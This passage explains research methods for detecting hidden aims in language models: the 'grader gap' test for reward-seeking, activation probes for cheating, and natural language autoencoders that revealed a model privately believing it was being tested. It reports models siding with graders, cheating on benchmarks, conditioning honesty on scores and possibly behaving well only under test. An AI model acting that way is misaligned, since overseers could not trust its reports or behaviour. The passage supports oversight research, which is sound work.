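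*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) lists "Does the model have an objective it wouldn't admit to if asked directly?" among the questions an overseer should be able to answer about a model. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to test for one such objective, *reward-seeking*, without asking the model. A reward-seeking model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. A grader is the program or model that scores outputs in training or testing.

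Their method deliberately creates a situation in which different aims call for different actions:

1. They write realistic articles and textbook passages in which graders reward one style of Python code, called list comprehensions, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops.
2. They train one copy of a model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed.
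3. They give both copies the same coding tasks and count how often each one writes comprehensions.

The *grader gap* is the difference between the two rates. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the leadership instead would have a negative gap. Setting two authorities against each other matters because a model might use comprehensions more often just from having read a lot about them.

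The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. The later versions sided more with the grader. When the documents described conflicts between users, developers and a fictional EU regulation, the gaps stayed small, so the change was specific to graders.

Two tests of honesty showed the same pattern. In one, the model could finish its task only by breaking a promise not to use a certain tool. In the other, it faced negative consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. In both, the late version's behaviour depended much more than the early version's on what it believed graders rewarded. An office assistant like this might send truthful messages only while it believed that honesty counted towards its score.

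The method also gave the right answers on models whose dispositions the researchers already knew. They trained three models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and in short Python tasks the method identified the right authority each time. A version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Since the unmodified model also had a positive gap, a positive gap alone isn't a sign of deliberate training to cheat, and comparing versions of a model is more informative than looking at a single score.

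This test provides stronger evidence about a model's aims than a trace could, but it covers less than the word "aim" suggests. Højmark and colleagues' definition doesn't distinguish between a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that uses it to protect some other goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several related motives are at least as plausible as reward-seeking and carry different risks. The test also requires training the model to change its beliefs, so a company that rents a model can't run it, and it can't establish why an agent took a particular action, such as sending an email.

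### Reading aims from model internals

Other researchers examine *activations*, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Two models that write the same words may have different activations, so the identical-trace argument does not apply to this evidence.

Goodfire, a company that studies model internals, used a model's internal activations to detect cheating on tasks. Its researchers took the average activations on simple examples of cheating and subtracted the average on honest ones, which gave a direction d. A detector called a probe can score new activations v by how far they point in that direction, d · v. Goodfire reports that its probes caught cheating that monitors of written reasoning had missed.

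The same study found cheating in 50% to 96% of runs across three open models and three benchmarks. This range includes cases where a model copied a solution from memory, so most runs did not necessarily involve an attempt to deceive. A high score shows that something related to cheating is active in the model, but it may not show whether the model is planning to cheat or has only noticed that it could.

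A probe looks for one concept that somebody chose in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a more open-ended tool at Anthropic. It uses two copies of the model under study. One turns an activation v into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct v from the description alone. Training rewards both for making the reconstruction v̂ close to v, which roughly means minimising

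$$\lVert v - \hat{v} \rVert^2.$$

A description that leaves out important information makes the reconstruction worse. In checks before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. This matters for the two office assistants because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable. A description could contain a false detail and still lead to a good reconstruction, so the researchers checked their main findings with independent methods. If the tool described the assistant as trying to get ticket 4812 closed, an investigator would have a promising lead but would still need to test it, for example with a ticket whose repair had failed.

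Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that could be useful within 18 months, partly because it fears that written reasoning will become less informative. Lindsey writes that this concern makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

Such monitors require access that investigators don't always have. As far as the public reports show, nobody examined the internals of the main model in the Hugging Face breach. Henry notes that by the time METR investigated, neither its staff nor OpenAI's researchers could query the model.
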